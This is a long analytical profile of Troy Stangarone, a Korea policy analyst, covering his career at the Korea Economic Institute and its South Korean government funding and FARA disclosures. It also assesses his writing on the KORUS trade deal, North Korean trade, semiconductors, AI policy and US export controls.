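# Troy Stangarone: his career and his work on Korean trade, technology and economic security

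## Education, Congress and the Korea Economic Institute

Troy Stangarone is a Washington analyst of South Korea's economy and foreign policy. He is a visiting senior fellow at the Korea Economic Institute of America (KEI), a policy institute on US-South Korea relations, and a non-resident fellow with the Carnegie Mellon Institute for Strategy and Technology. KEI describes his field in its current biography of him as the intersection of trade, technology and foreign policy on the Korean Peninsula and in the Indo-Pacific. He writes a column for The Korea Times, contributes to the online magazine The Diplomat, and co-chairs the steering committee of the North Korea Economic Forum at George Washington University.

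Much of this work is now called economic security, which means treating supply chains, technology and investment as matters of national security. An analyst studying a Korean-owned chip plant in China, for example, would ask whether Washington might cut off its equipment or Beijing its materials, as well as the pure trade question of whether it makes money. Stangarone came to such questions through Congress and trade policy, and he spent most of his career at an institute that the South Korean government funds.

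### Early career and fellowships

Stangarone earned a bachelor's degree in political science and economics from the University of Memphis and a master's in international relations from the London School of Economics. His published biographies don't give the years of either degree. He worked on Capitol Hill from 2000 to 2003, handling foreign affairs and trade for Robert Torricelli, a Democratic senator from New Jersey, and started at KEI in 2005. These dates come from a biography for the *Asan Plenum*, a conference held by the Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul.

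Some biographies of Stangarone say he was an aide to James McGreevey, governor of New Jersey. The job appears in an older Korea Economic Institute (KEI) biography and in the announcement of his appointment to the Wilson Center, a Washington research institution. KEI's current biography and the Asan Institute's biographies omit it, and no source gives its dates. McGreevey held office from January 2002 to November 2004, so Stangarone could have worked for him between the Senate and KEI, but this is a guess based only on the dates.

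He stayed at the Korea Economic Institute (KEI) for about nineteen years. KEI's *Supplemental Statement* (2024), one of its six-monthly disclosures to the US Justice Department, lists 9 August 2024 as the date his connection with KEI's South Korean funder ended. He then moved to the Wilson Center.

He held two fellowships during those years. In 2012-2013 he was an International Affairs Fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, and worked in South Korea under the Asan Institute's sponsorship. In 2018-2019, according to a later biography for the Asan Institute's *Asan Symposium*, he was a POSCO visiting fellow at the East-West Center, a research institution in Honolulu. POSCO is a South Korean steelmaker. *Foreign Policy* described him at that point as on leave from KEI, where he was senior director for congressional affairs and trade. By December 2020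 his title was senior director and fellow. His work seems to have changed little, since KEI's older biography lists him under that title and as still in charge of its relations with Congress.

### What KEI does, and what he did there

The Korea Economic Institute (KEI) is a non-profit corporation that dates from January 1982. It says its aim is to help Americans understand the relationship with South Korea. It publishes research and commentary, holds public events and private discussions in Washington, and sends Korean and American diplomats to speak in other US cities.

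In 2023, near the end of Stangarone's time at the Korea Economic Institute (KEI), its largest planned event was the Opinion Leaders Seminar, according to a work plan it later filed with the Justice Department (Korea Economic Institute, 2025). The seminar was to be two days of off-the-record talks between Korean and American officials and experts, and KEI budgeted for twelve business-class tickets at $8,000 each to bring people to it. KEI also planned to work with the East-West Center to support a study group on Korea for congressional staff. The year's subjects included economic security and the effects of technology, climate change and security threats.

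Stangarone managed the institute's trade and economic projects and its relations with Congress and Washington's trade community. He also edited KEI's annual volume, Korea's Economy, and oversaw its blog, The Peninsula, which carries short pieces on current issues. For example, KEI's economic policy analyst wrote a post about South Korea's prospects of taking part in the G7, the group of large industrial democracies (Ramage, 2024).

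The annual volume had longer essays by outside scholars. In the Korea Economic Institute's *Korea's Economy 2012*, for which Stangarone was KEI editor, Kim Heungchong wrote on what East Asia could learn from Europe about regional integration. The part on prospects for economic reform in North Korea included an analysis of the North's economy by the economist Marcus Noland and a commentary by Moon Chung-in, "The Sunshine Policy is Not, and was Not, a Failed Policy". Moon was defending the engagement with Pyongyang that South Korean governments had pursued from 1998 to 2008. KEI published his defence with South Korean government money, although Lee Myung-bak, the president at the time, had turned away from the policy.

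### KIEP and the Foreign Agents Registration Act

KEI's money comes from the Korea Institute for International Economic Policy (KIEP), a public research body that studies the world economy for the South Korean government, which established and funds it. KIEP's grant to KEI for 2023 was 3.92 billion won, which KEI valued at $3,156,414. The grant had been the same in won since 2021, but its dollar value dropped from about $3.47 million in 2021 to $2.98 million in 2022 after the won fell. KEI planned to spend $3,539,155 in 2023 and to cover the difference with money left over from 2022.

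Because of this arrangement, KEI registers under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA), a 1938 US law that requires those who do certain public or political work for foreign principals to register and disclose it. "Agent" is a legal term here and does not imply spying. The forms define "political activity" as anything a person does believing or intending that it will influence US officials, or any section of the American public, on US policy or on the interests and policies of a foreign government. That definition easily covers a think tank that publishes on trade policy with a foreign government's money.

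In its registration papers, the Korea Economic Institute (2024) classed its principal, KIEP, as a foreign government. A registrant must file its contract with the principal, its receipts and spending, a log of its contacts, and copies of the material it distributes, which must also carry a label. These filings are public. For the six months to the end of August 2024, KEI reported receiving $1,571,293 from KIEP and spending $1,515,042. The log for those months lists emails with students and journalists, calls with State Department desk officers and attempts to arrange meetings in Senate offices. It doesn't identify which KEI employee made each contact, so it can't be used to trace Stangarone's own work with Congress. The same filing lists him among people who had filed individual short-form registrations and had since ended their connection with KIEP.

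KEI also filed his articles, including those he wrote for other publications. The department's FARA unit received Stangarone's *COVID-19 Underscores the Benefits of South Korea's Artificial Intelligence Push* (2020) on 7 December 2020, the day The Diplomat published it, and *The Impact of COVID-19 on South Korean Trade in 2020* (2021) in February 2021.

Some publications gave readers more information about KEI's backing than others did. KEI's own publications carried the FARA label. Foreign Policy printed the registration and KIEP's origins beside Stangarone's name. In the filed copies of his Diplomat articles, the author's note gives only his title at KEI, so readers unfamiliar with the institute would have had to look up who paid for it.

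### Does the funding colour the analysis?

An institute that depends on one government's money has reason not to offend that government. Its analysts may soften a conclusion or choose a safer subject without anyone telling them to.

The documents lend this worry some support. Under the agreement that the Korea Economic Institute (2025) filed, KEI and KIEP settle the annual work plan together, KIEP approves the budget, and KIEP's representatives may "consult and advise on the policy and direction" of KEI's activities. Both sides had signed the agreement by mid-July 2024, but it took effect in January 2025, after Stangarone had left. According to the Korea Economic Institute's *Registration Statement* (2024), the institute's president sets its direction with guidance from KEI's board and the president of KIEP, and one senior staff member reviews everything KEI writes, including pieces for outside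 publications. These rules date from late 2024 and may differ from those of earlier years, but they make it hard to treat a KEI analyst's newspaper columns as wholly separate from the institute.

Disclosure also has limits. The blog freekorea.us' *On Think Tanks, Propaganda, the Foreign Agents' Registration Act, and Korea* (2014) noted that such records omit diplomats' own contacts and contributions that recipients need not report or do not report. Registration can also come late. O'Carroll (2026), in *Korea Foundation's US office registers under FARA, then terminates filing*, reported that the foundation's office registered only in October 2026, on the Justice Department's recommendation, for activities between 2021 and 2024. KEI's record is better on this point, since it was already printing the FARA label in 2012.

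In *Message from the President*, Scott Snyder, who became KEI's president in April 2024, writes that the South Korean government funds KEI in full through KIEP and that an independent board oversees the institute. He also writes that KEI takes no positions on specific policies, while its staff express their own views. His description of the board as independent needs qualifying, because the board KEI listed in September 2024 included Kim June Dong, whom KEI also named as the official it deals with at KIEP. A statement that views are the author's own makes the author responsible for them but doesn't show what influenced them.

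Stangarone (2022) criticised Seoul directly in *South Korea Can Do More in the Battle Against COVID-19*. He wrote that South Korea had the world's tenth-largest economy but ranked 27th among vaccine donors, with a little over 3.1 million doses. Spain, a smaller economy with more infections and deaths, had given more than 62.5 million, and Japan, which like South Korea had been slow to vaccinate its own people, had given nearly 42.7 million. Seoul had also paid only 27 percent of its "fair share" of the last budget for the ACT-Accelerator, the international scheme to get tests, treatments and vaccines to poorer countries. At a summit on 12 May 2022, it pledged another $300 million for 2023 to 2025 but nothing more for the current year.

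Stangarone acknowledged that a government has to protect its own population first, and only about 15 percent of South Koreans were fully vaccinated by August 2021. But four months later the figure was above 80 percent, and he said the country could afford to give because it had the lowest debt relative to GDP among the ten largest economies. He wanted Seoul to give more money, donate oxygen and medicines directly, and build coalitions to get supplies to remote places.

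The Diplomat published the column on 16 May 2022, and KEI sent a copy to the Justice Department's FARA unit by the next morning. In it, a KEI employee criticized the South Korean government by name and with figures. The column is enough to refute the crude version of the objection, that KIEP's money buys praise.

This was a fairly gentle test, though, because Yoon Suk-yeol had become president six days earlier, most of the record under criticism belonged to his predecessor, and Stangarone presented larger donations as a way for Yoon to reach his own goal of a bigger role in the world. The subject also didn't set Seoul against Washington. That autumn Stangarone wrote about a harder case, the electric-vehicle provisions of the US Inflation Reduction Act. According to the summary on The Diplomat's author page, South Korea saw these provisions as a violation of trade rules. KEI told KIEP that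 the same law had been a major subject of its work in 2022. Any analyst of Korean trade would have covered the law that year, so the overlap doesn't prove bias, but a lean towards Seoul would show on questions of this kind.

One column is not enough to establish how often he held back or which subjects he passed over. That would require comparing many of his articles with those of analysts who take no Korean money, or with his own work after he left KEI. The second comparison would be imperfect, because Hyundai Motor and the Korea Foundation, whose American office registered late, had supported the creation of the Wilson Center's Korea centre, which he went on to direct. By 2026 he was back at KEI, whose *Supplemental Statement* (2026) reached the FARA unit that March.

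## Writing on trade agreements and North Korea, 2005 to 2022

Stangarone became known for his work on the Korea-US Free Trade Agreement (KORUS FTA). South Korea and the United States announced the negotiations within months of his arrival at KEI, and he followed the agreement through its signing, a long delay in Congress, a renegotiation and its tenth anniversary. By 2011, when he gave the lecture *The impact of KORUS (Korea-United States Free Trade Agreement) on American business*, he was KEI's specialist on the subject, wrote two monthly columns for its newsletter, and had published on the agreement in newspapers including the Korea Herald and the Memphis Commercial Appeal.

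### What the KORUS FTA did

The agreement took effect on 15 March 2012. It removed tariffs within five years on over 95 percent of US goods sold to South Korea and gave most Korean goods duty-free entry to the United States, as Stangarone explains in an article for the Korea Economic Institute's *A Strategic Reset of the U.S.-South Korea Alliance under Trump and Lee* (2025). It also addressed non-tariff barriers, such as safety standards that made foreign carmakers modify their vehicles. The Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) lists twenty standing committees and working groups under the agreement, where officials can raise problems with cars, medicines or customs checks.

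Supporters expected the agreement to reduce the US trade deficit with South Korea. Instead, the deficit in goods more than doubled between 2011 and 2015, from $11.6 billion to $25.8 billion according to Stangarone's article, or from $13.2 billion to $28.3 billion in another data series. Donald Trump campaigned in 2016 against what he called a "job-killing deal".

### Before ratification

The two governments signed the agreement in June 2007, but it stalled in Washington for four years. Members of Congress complained that American carmakers had difficulty entering the South Korean market and that South Korea still restricted American beef after a case of mad cow disease in the United States. Critics often noted that Korean companies sold nearly 775,000 cars in the United States in 2007, while American companies sold only 6,500 in South Korea.

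In *Moving the KORUS FTA Forward in a Time of Economic Uncertainty*, Stangarone (2008) argued that this comparison was misleading. About 250,000 of the Korean cars came from Hyundai's plant in Alabama. The 6,500 figure left out more than 125,000 cars that General Motors had made and sold through its Korean subsidiary. When cars were counted by who owned the maker, American companies had 12.8 percent of the Korean market and Korean companies had about 5 percent of the American market.

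This is a good answer to the claim that American companies couldn't sell cars in South Korea, but a weaker one to concerns about American jobs, because GM's Korean cars were made in Korean factories. Stangarone acknowledged this, writing that American companies could sell more in South Korea without creating jobs in the United States.

With Detroit's carmakers close to collapse, he suggested suspending the car provisions until the industry recovered, up to a set time limit. The final agreement also delayed tariff cuts on cars, but on fixed dates. The 2007 text would have ended South Korea's car tariff immediately and phased out the American one over three years. Under a revision in December 2010, South Korea halved its tariff at the start and kept the rest until the fifth year. The US tariff of 2.5 percent lasted until 2016, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021).

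Just before Congress voted, Stangarone (2011), in *Looking Ahead to KORUS FTA Ratification*, used official forecasts to make the economic case for the agreement. The US International Trade Commission expected it to add $9.7 billion to $10.9 billion to US exports. KIEP, which funds KEI, estimated that it would raise South Korea's GDP by 0.32 to 5.97 percent, a range too wide to be very informative. He also argued that the United States now needed the agreement to keep up with South Korea's other free-trade partners, including the European Union, whose agreement had already come into force.

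After the vote, Stangarone warned readers not to expect too much for American carmakers, since European makers would have a price advantage for several years. He was right, and American brands continued to trail European ones. The export forecast looked less accurate at first. *Stabilizing the U.S.-Korea Trade Agenda Under Trump and Moon* (Overby, Snyder and colleagues, 2020), a Council on Foreign Relations paper that Stangarone co-wrote, reports that US exports to South Korea fell slightly between 2011 and 2015. Exports might have fallen further without the agreement, so the decline doesn't refute the forecast, but it made the agreement harder to defend.

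### The first renegotiation

In spring 2017 Trump said he would renegotiate the agreement or withdraw from it. Stangarone (2017), in *Withdrawing from KORUS*, argued that withdrawal would increase the deficit. He relied mainly on a US International Trade Commission estimate that the deficit would have been $16 billion higher without the agreement. He also noted that US exports of goods covered by the agreement had grown by 18 percent, while exports of other goods had fallen by 20 percent.

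That comparison is more useful than the total deficit, because a slowdown in the Korean economy should affect both groups. But the two groups contain different products, whose prices and demand may have moved differently for other reasons. His example of beef is easier to check. South Korea was phasing out a 40 percent tariff on American beef, and Australia had a similar deal two years behind the American one. If the United States withdrew, American ranchers, but not Australian ones, would face the tariff again.

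Stangarone attributed the US trade deficit with South Korea mainly to weak South Korean consumer spending, which he traced to old-age poverty, expensive education and youth unemployment. Critics rejected explanations based on weak Korean demand. Common Dreams (2018), a progressive news site, carried a statement noting that South Korea's GDP had risen 15 percent in the agreement's first five years and that its unemployment rate had averaged 3.4 percent. Over that time, the US deficit with South Korea had grown 85 percent, while the overall US deficit had shrunk by 5 percent. These figures suggest that South Korea was not in a slump, but they don't rule out weak consumer spending, because an economy can grow through exports while its households spend little.

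The two governments agreed on a revision in 2018. According to USTR's *Fact Sheet on U.S.-Korea Free Trade Agreement Outcomes*, the 25 percent US tariff on trucks, due to end by 2021, would stay until 2041. The limit on cars that each American carmaker could sell in South Korea under American instead of Korean safety standards doubled to 50,000 a year. USTR presented these changes as a way to cut the deficit.

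Overby and colleagues called the results "mostly cosmetic", and their evidence supports this. No American company had reached the old limit of 25,000 cars, and no Korean company was selling trucks in the United States. The separate steel deal had a larger immediate effect. South Korea agreed to limit its steel exports to 70 percent of their recent average to avoid tariffs under Section 232, a US law that allows tariffs on imports found to threaten national security. Its steel shipments to the United States fell by about a quarter in the first eleven months of 2018.

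In a journal article summarised in the Korea Economic Institute's *KEI's Troy Stangarone on U.S.-ROK Economic Tensions* (2019), Stangarone argued that earlier American presidents had tried to negotiate fair rules, while Trump wanted particular outcomes. He also thought the American and South Korean governments were neglecting newer industries. *Time to look beyond KORUS FTA* (Stangarone, 2019) covered self-driving cars and artificial intelligence, and the Council on Foreign Relations paper proposed a joint committee to discuss standards for them.

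### The assessment after ten years

In *Korea-US Free Trade Agreement Turns 10* (The Diplomat, 2022), Stangarone judged that most stakeholders in both countries were probably satisfied with the agreement. Trade in goods had risen 68 percent, from $100.8 billion in 2011 to $169.1 billion in 2021. US beef exports had roughly doubled to $1.1 billion. The stock of South Korean investment in the United States had more than tripled by 2020, to $63.7 billion. He considered it a failure that the agreement had not protected South Korea from the steel quota.

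Stangarone's own figures suggest that much of the growth in trade had causes other than the agreement. US goods exports to South Korea grew by about $28.6 billion over the decade, and crude oil and natural gas made up nearly $18 billion of that, or about three-fifths. He wrote that the energy boom probably owed less to the agreement than to the end of the US ban on crude oil exports in 2015 and the opening of US gas export terminals in 2016. When he repeated the figures at the end of the year in *2022 in Review*, he mentioned the oil ban and the terminals but left out that judgment.

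His claim that the deficit was slightly smaller in 2019 than before the agreement is also open to question. The Congressional Research Service found that US goods imports from South Korea grew 36 percent between 2011 and 2019, while exports grew 29 percent. Imports were already larger, so on American figures the deficit must have widened. Stangarone was probably using South Korean customs data, which give different totals for the same trade.

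The car figures have a similar problem. He reported that US vehicle exports rose from $347 million to $3.5 billion, and from 8,252 vehicles to 30,759. Together, these figures would mean that the average price rose from about $42,000 to about $114,000. The two series must cover different vehicles, perhaps all American-made vehicles in one and only American brands in the other, a distinction he had explained carefully in 2008.

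His evidence shows that trade and investment grew under the agreement and that some of the harm people feared, such as a lasting decline in South Korea's cattle herd, did not happen. It doesn't show how much of the growth the agreement caused, and he cited no survey showing that stakeholders were satisfied.

### THAAD and Japan's export restrictions

Two disputes between South Korea and its neighbours led Stangarone to write more about security in his work on trade. The first began in 2016, when South Korea decided to host THAAD, an American missile defence system, after a North Korean nuclear test. China objected that the system's radar could see into Chinese territory. It never announced sanctions, but fewer Chinese tourists visited South Korea, and China cited fire safety when it shut nearly all the stores in China owned by Lotte, the Korean company that had provided the land for THAAD.

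In *Why China Lost Its Battle with South Korea Over THAAD*, Stangarone (2017) estimated what the dispute cost South Korea. He multiplied the fall in Chinese visitors by average spending per visitor to get $7.3 billion, then added $1.78 billion for Lotte's closures. The tourism figure assumes that all the missing tourists stayed away because of THAAD. He regarded the total as a minimum, though, because he couldn't count the losses in Korean music and television.

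He argued that China failed because it wouldn't accept real economic costs itself. South Korean exports to China rose 13.4 percent in the first nine months of 2017, which fits his view that China had chosen targets that would not lead to Chinese job losses. He contrasted this with the "Garlic War" before China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. In that dispute, China threatened $500 million of South Korean exports over $15 million of garlic, and Seoul gave in within six weeks.

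China failed to stop the deployment, but whether it "lost" is less clear, as Stangarone himself recognized. China had never announced any sanctions, so it had none to lift, and Seoul couldn't be sure which measures were connected to THAAD. That uncertainty could make a future government hesitate before deploying a second system.

The second dispute began in July 2019, when Japan tightened controls on three chemicals that South Korean companies use to make computer chips. A South Korean court had ordered Japanese companies to compensate victims of wartime forced labour. Japan said it was acting on security concerns, but Stangarone pointed out that its announcement had come with a fact sheet about forced labour. He also thought the response was out of proportion. In *Japan's Economic Restrictions on South Korea Are Overkill* (Korea Economic Institute, 2019), he estimated that compensating all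 1,300 plaintiffs would cost about $175 million, while Samsung alone could lose billions.

The fact sheet is good evidence that Japan linked the two issues. The cost comparison is weaker, because Japan objected to paying anything, holding that a 1965 treaty had settled such claims. The damage also differed from what he had warned of. Kim (2024), in *Responding to Semiconductor Supply Chain Disruptions*, found that Japan did not block exports in practice, but that the announcement alone created enough uncertainty to change how Korean chipmakers behaved.

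According to the Korea Economic Institute's *KEI’s Troy Stangarone comments on the corrosion of rules-based trade system* (2019), Stangarone saw Japan's controls, China's informal sanctions and the US use of Section 232 as examples of governments stretching the meaning of national security to gain economic leverage. All three also put pressure on South Korea, so his criticism matched Seoul's interests.

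### North Korea: sanctions and summits

Stangarone's work on North Korea covered diplomacy and trade. In August 2017 he wrote for the website China-US Focus that UN sanctions on the North still had loopholes and that closing them would require China's help. In April 2018 he predicted that Trump would meet North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, because each had reasons to prefer dealing directly with the other. In May he added that a summit would produce broad aspirations but no detailed agreement.

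Both predictions were correct. Trump and Kim met in Singapore that June and signed a short, general statement, and their second summit in February 2019 ended without a deal. The Council on Foreign Relations paper then looked at what a real settlement would require. For example, if South Korea reopened the jointly run factories at Kaesong and hoped to sell their products in the United States under the KORUS FTA, it would have to respect sanctions and ensure North Korean workers received their wages directly.

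### Inferring conditions from customs figures

North Korea publishes almost no economic data, so analysts use "mirror statistics", the figures its trading partners report. If Chinese customs records $1 million of exports to North Korea, an analyst counts $1 million of North Korean imports. The method works fairly well because China accounts for about 95 percent of North Korea's recorded trade.

Stangarone used these figures to study North Korea's decision to close its border in January 2020 to keep out COVID-19. In *Pandemic's impact on North Korea's trade with China*, Stangarone (2020) judged early on that the closure had probably limited any outbreak but badly hurt trade. He used the method most fully a year later in *Global Trade Is Recovering From the Pandemic. North Korea's Economy Isn't* (2021), published in The Diplomat.

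He first ruled out weak demand in China. By December 2020 China's total imports were 6.5 percent higher than a year before, so its recovery should have helped North Korea too. He then traced North Korea's monthly exports to China, which dropped to about $616,000 in March 2020, recovered to $9.1 million in June, and declined again as the government tightened its border rules before two major political events.

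Stangarone found another clue in the kinds of goods traded. In the first two months of 2021, North Korea sold China $3.2 million of hydroelectric power and less than $2,500 of everything else. Electricity can cross a border without a driver or a train crew, so one would expect this pattern if fear of infection had stopped the trade. Russia's trade figures also fit this explanation. Its grain sales to North Korea had risen from $3.8 million to $15.4 million in 2020, but by December its exports to the North had fallen to zero. Since trade stopped with both partners, the cause was more likely to be in North Korea than in China or Russia.

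His conclusion about the border is therefore well supported, but customs figures leave out smuggling. *China-North Korea Trade* (2020), from 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, said Chinese data were invaluable but incomplete for this reason. In an example from Stangarone's article, recorded petroleum imports from China fell to zero before the last quarter of 2020, yet a UN report he cited suggested that petroleum smuggled in through September had exceeded sanctions limits.

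Trade data also can't show directly how people were living. Stangarone based his claim that food had become scarcer on a US Department of Agriculture estimate that a million more North Koreans had become food insecure. Lost imports of food and farm supplies are a plausible cause, but floods and typhoons also hit the country in the summer of 2020, and the data can't separate their effect from that of the border closure.

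Sanctions had reduced North Korea's trade with China by more in absolute terms than the closure did. The Japan Times (2020) reported that this trade fell 73 percent in the first nine months of 2020, compared with 57 percent in the same months of 2018, when sanctions had tightened, but the 2020 drop was from a much smaller base.

*Why Has North Korea Struggled to Normalize Trade With China?* (Stangarone, November 2021) explained why reports of a reopening kept proving wrong. Trade had risen for four months and then fallen 40 percent in October. Stangarone attributed part of the fall to power shortages in China, but thought the main obstacle was that both countries were trying to eliminate COVID-19. Rail service resumed on 1 November, he wrote, and stopped about a week later because of an outbreak in the Chinese border city of Dandong. He expected North Korea to keep struggling without vaccines,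 medicines and mass testing. North Korea admitted its first outbreak in May 2022. The next month, he used trade figures to show that it had increased its imports of medical supplies only afterwards.

### The range of his articles for The Diplomat

By the time Stangarone was at the Wilson Center, his author page at The Diplomat ran to seven pages of about twelve posts each, or roughly eighty articles. One of those pages lists twelve articles from November 2021 to October 2022. Three were about North Korea's trade and the pandemic. In the others he wrote about South Korea's falling population, its dependence on Russian fuel, its attempts to repair relations with Japan, the return of large military exercises with the United States, and the KORUS anniversary. In January 2022 he argued that cooperation on technology would reshape the U.S.-South Korea alliance.

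## The turn to semiconductors and AI, 2020 to 2024

Stangarone came to write about semiconductors through the trade dispute over Japan's 2019 controls on chip-making chemicals. From 2020 he also wrote about technology itself. In these articles he repeatedly worries that South Korea makes much of the world's advanced hardware but is weak in the software that runs on it.

Stangarone set out an early version in December 2020, in his Diplomat article on South Korea's AI plans. He began with how South Korean companies had used AI in the pandemic. Seegene had used it to develop a COVID-19 test in three weeks instead of a few months, and Lunit had built a system to help doctors read chest X-rays. SK Telecom had adapted a voice assistant for elderly people so that it could check on patients in quarantine. He mentioned concerns about how companies would use the data from such monitoring, but didn't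 pursue them.

Most of the article covered the Moon Jae-in government's plans. In 2018 the government called for spending 2.2 trillion won on AI research over five years and opening six graduate schools. A year later it promised 2,000 AI-based factories. After the pandemic began, it added $11 billion over three years for data, networks and AI. Stangarone wrote that the national AI strategy, if successful, should add as much as $390 billion to a $1.64 trillion economy by 2030. He didn't explain the assumptions behind this estimate, which equals nearly a quarter of GDP.

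He was more specific about the obstacles. Samsung held more AI patents than any other company, but observers didn't count it or any other chaebol, as South Korea's big conglomerates are known, among the firms shaping the field. No South Korean company appeared on a prominent list of the top 100 AI start-ups. Women made up only 18 percent of the country's AI researchers, and he warned that such a narrow group could build its biases into the technology.

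### Technology and the alliance

In *Why Tech Cooperation Will Reshape South Korea-U.S. Relations*, published in The Diplomat in January 2022, Stangarone argued that three changes were pushing the two countries' military alliance towards technology. One was competition between the United States and China. Globalisation had helped China catch up technologically while weakening American industry, so Washington needed its allies' factories. South Korean companies had announced nearly $40 billion of investment in the United States around the time of a 2021 summit.

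Technology was also changing what made a country powerful. Stangarone expected AI to affect economic growth, cybersecurity and how wars are fought. The move from fossil fuels to batteries and renewable energy would favour countries that manufacture over countries that own resources. South Korean companies were to build 11 of the 13 large battery plants due in the United States by 2025.

The third change was demographic. South Korea's working-age population had been shrinking since 2017. The government planned to cut the armed forces from 620,000 to 500,000, and Stangarone thought low birth rates would make even that number impossible to maintain. The military was already looking at AI-powered drones, and he wanted the allies to discuss which technologies could replace missing soldiers. He said they would also have to consider the ethical use of autonomous weapons, but he didn't say which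 weapons he would allow or how much control humans should keep.

Stangarone's main proposal was to choose partners separately for each technology. Companies in China, the United States, Europe, South Korea and Japan held the patents behind 5G mobile networks, so a purely American-Korean project to develop 6G would leave out important companies. His model for choosing partners to suit a task was AUKUS, the security pact between Australia, Britain and the United States. But choosing the most capable partners for 6G would mean including Chinese companies. Stangarone also wanted the United States and South Korea to install Samsung equipment in Southeast Asia to make networks there more secure, which suggests that he wouldn't have chosen partners on capability alone, but he didn't explain how to weigh capability against trust.

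Stangarone thought the most interesting digital project would be an international "data dam". South Korea had built one at home to store data in standard formats that small and medium-sized companies could use for AI. In his version, countries and companies that accepted common standards and privacy protections could add data and use the shared collection. A small manufacturer could train a system on far more examples than it could collect itself. But companies with the most valuable data would have the least reason to share it, and he offered no way to persuade them.

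He also wanted talks on digital trade to cover the "disclosure and liability of algorithms", roughly what companies must reveal about their automated systems and who is responsible when those systems cause harm. He mentioned this only in part of one sentence and did not propose a rule.

Stangarone expected friction because, he wrote, South Korea would not let its chip industry be hollowed out to rebuild the American one and was unlikely to take steps aimed directly at China. Two American laws and a set of export rules tested both predictions before the end of the year.

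### The Inflation Reduction Act dispute

The Inflation Reduction Act of August 2022 gave American buyers a tax credit of up to $7,500 for electric vehicles, but only those assembled in North America. Hyundai and Kia built all their electric vehicles overseas and didn't expect to produce any in the United States until 2025. A South Korean official called the law a "betrayal" because Korean companies had just promised to invest heavily in the United States, including more than $13 billion for battery production.

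In *Inflation Reduction Act Roils South Korea-US Relations* (The Diplomat, 2022), Stangarone agreed with Seoul that the law broke trade rules. He wrote that the assembly requirement was contrary to the national treatment provisions of the KORUS FTA, which bar a government from treating imported goods worse than domestic ones once they have entered the market. A tax credit that excludes imported cars looks like a breach of that rule, but he made the point in one sentence and didn't consider Washington's possible defences.

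In *Complexity of Inflation Reduction Act*, written for Korean readers, Stangarone (2022) focused on why Congress had written the law this way. Republicans opposed the bill's larger predecessor, so Democrats needed the votes of all 50 of their senators. One of them, Joe Manchin, negotiated the final text, which the Biden administration could only accept or reject. The law also set conditions on where battery minerals and parts came from, to reduce dependence on China, which refined about 60 percent of the world's lithium.

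South Korea had the same dependence, with more than 80 percent of its imported lithium, cobalt and graphite coming from China. Stangarone saw this as a reason for Washington to help, because Korean companies and their joint ventures would supply most of the new American battery capacity. If they couldn't change suppliers by 2025, the American move to electric vehicles would suffer too.

Stangarone took Seoul's side on the legal question, but despite KEI's funding, he also explained Washington's constraints to a Korean audience. He wrote in The Diplomat that the law could eventually help Korean battery makers by keeping Chinese rivals out of the American market.

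Both September articles describe the condition as assembly in the United States. In his January 2023 Korea Times column, Stangarone correctly describes it as assembly in the United States, Canada or Mexico. The difference didn't help Hyundai or Kia, which had no electric-vehicle plant in any of the three countries.

Stangarone was too pessimistic in judging that the law had damaged the short-term prospects of Korean electric vehicles. *How the US solved South Korea's problems with electric vehicle subsidies*, a later economics paper, found that Korean exports of these vehicles to the United States grew even after the law took effect, partly because of the Treasury's regulations.

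### The October 2022 export controls

Export controls require companies to get a government licence before they send certain goods or technology abroad. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department extended them to advanced computing chips and equipment for making chips in China. *A Seismic Shift*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, called this the most expansive export-control action in decades.

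The controls on equipment depended on what a Chinese plant made. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), a supplier needed a licence if the plant produced any of the following:

- logic chips, which do the calculating, with advanced transistor designs at 16 or 14 nanometres or below
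- DRAM, a computer's working memory, at 18 nanometres or less
- NAND, which stores data without power, with 128 or more layers of memory cells

Officials would normally refuse the licence for Chinese-owned plants, but would decide case by case for plants owned by multinational companies, including Samsung and its South Korean rival SK Hynix. Memory makers cut their costs by fitting more data onto each chip, so a plant that can't buy new equipment gradually becomes uncompetitive.

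The bureau justified the American controls on military grounds, arguing that China used advanced chips to produce weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions, and to develop autonomous military systems. It also cited surveillance of Chinese citizens. The law firm Arnold & Porter's advisory *US Government Expands Export Controls on Semiconductor and Supercomputer Items* (2022) reported that officials at a briefing that month said they now wanted to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". That aim makes even a commercial chip plant in China a potential concern, because its equipment and skills could support Chinese industry more widely.

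Washington gave the Korean companies temporary relief from its export restrictions. Global Trade Alert's *South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix receives one-year exemption from US export restrictions* dates the company's exemption to 12 October 2022. Validated End-User status, a longer-lasting authorisation, came later.

### The brief for Congress

In April 2023, Stangarone addressed this uncertainty in a four-part case to American lawmakers, written for the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research institute. *The Role of South Korea in the U.S. Semiconductor Supply Chain Strategy* (Stangarone, 2023) began with the market shares of Samsung and SK Hynix, which together had nearly 70 percent of the world DRAM market and about half of the NAND market in 2022. Semiconductors made up 18.9 percent of South Korea's exports.

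Much of the production was in China. Samsung made 40 percent of its NAND in Xi'an, and SK Hynix made half of its DRAM and more than 30 percent of its NAND in Wuxi and Dalian. Together with the two companies' market share, these figures suggest that their Chinese plants supplied very roughly 15 to 20 percent of the world's NAND, though market share measures sales and the plant figures measure output. Even so, a sudden loss of equipment would clearly have affected buyers well beyond South Korea.

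The brief also covered the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidises chip production in the United States. South Korean companies objected to giving the Commerce Department information about their management, technology and expected profits. They also disliked having to share profits and accept limits on their plants in China.

*Protecting U.S. Taxpayers* (2023), a fact sheet from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains the financial conditions. Applicants had to submit a detailed financial model so that officials could offer the smallest subsidy that would still secure the investment. Companies receiving more than $150 million also had to share part of any returns that exceeded their own projections by more than a set amount, which discouraged them from forecasting low profits to get a larger grant. The concern about confidentiality was still reasonable, since profit forecasts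 and production details are valuable to competitors.

Companies that received CHIPS subsidies faced limits on expanding in China for ten years. The U.S. Department of Commerce set out the final rule in September 2023 in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Final National Security Guardrails for CHIPS for America*. A recipient could not expand an advanced plant in China by more than 5 percent, and the limit on new production lines at plants making older chips was 10 percent. Routine equipment upgrades were allowed, but the department could take back the whole subsidy if a company broke the rules. In *Korea's CHIPS Concerns are Mildly Assuaged*, KEI analyst Ramage judged that Korean companies were on firmer ground but remained uncertain about access to American technology.

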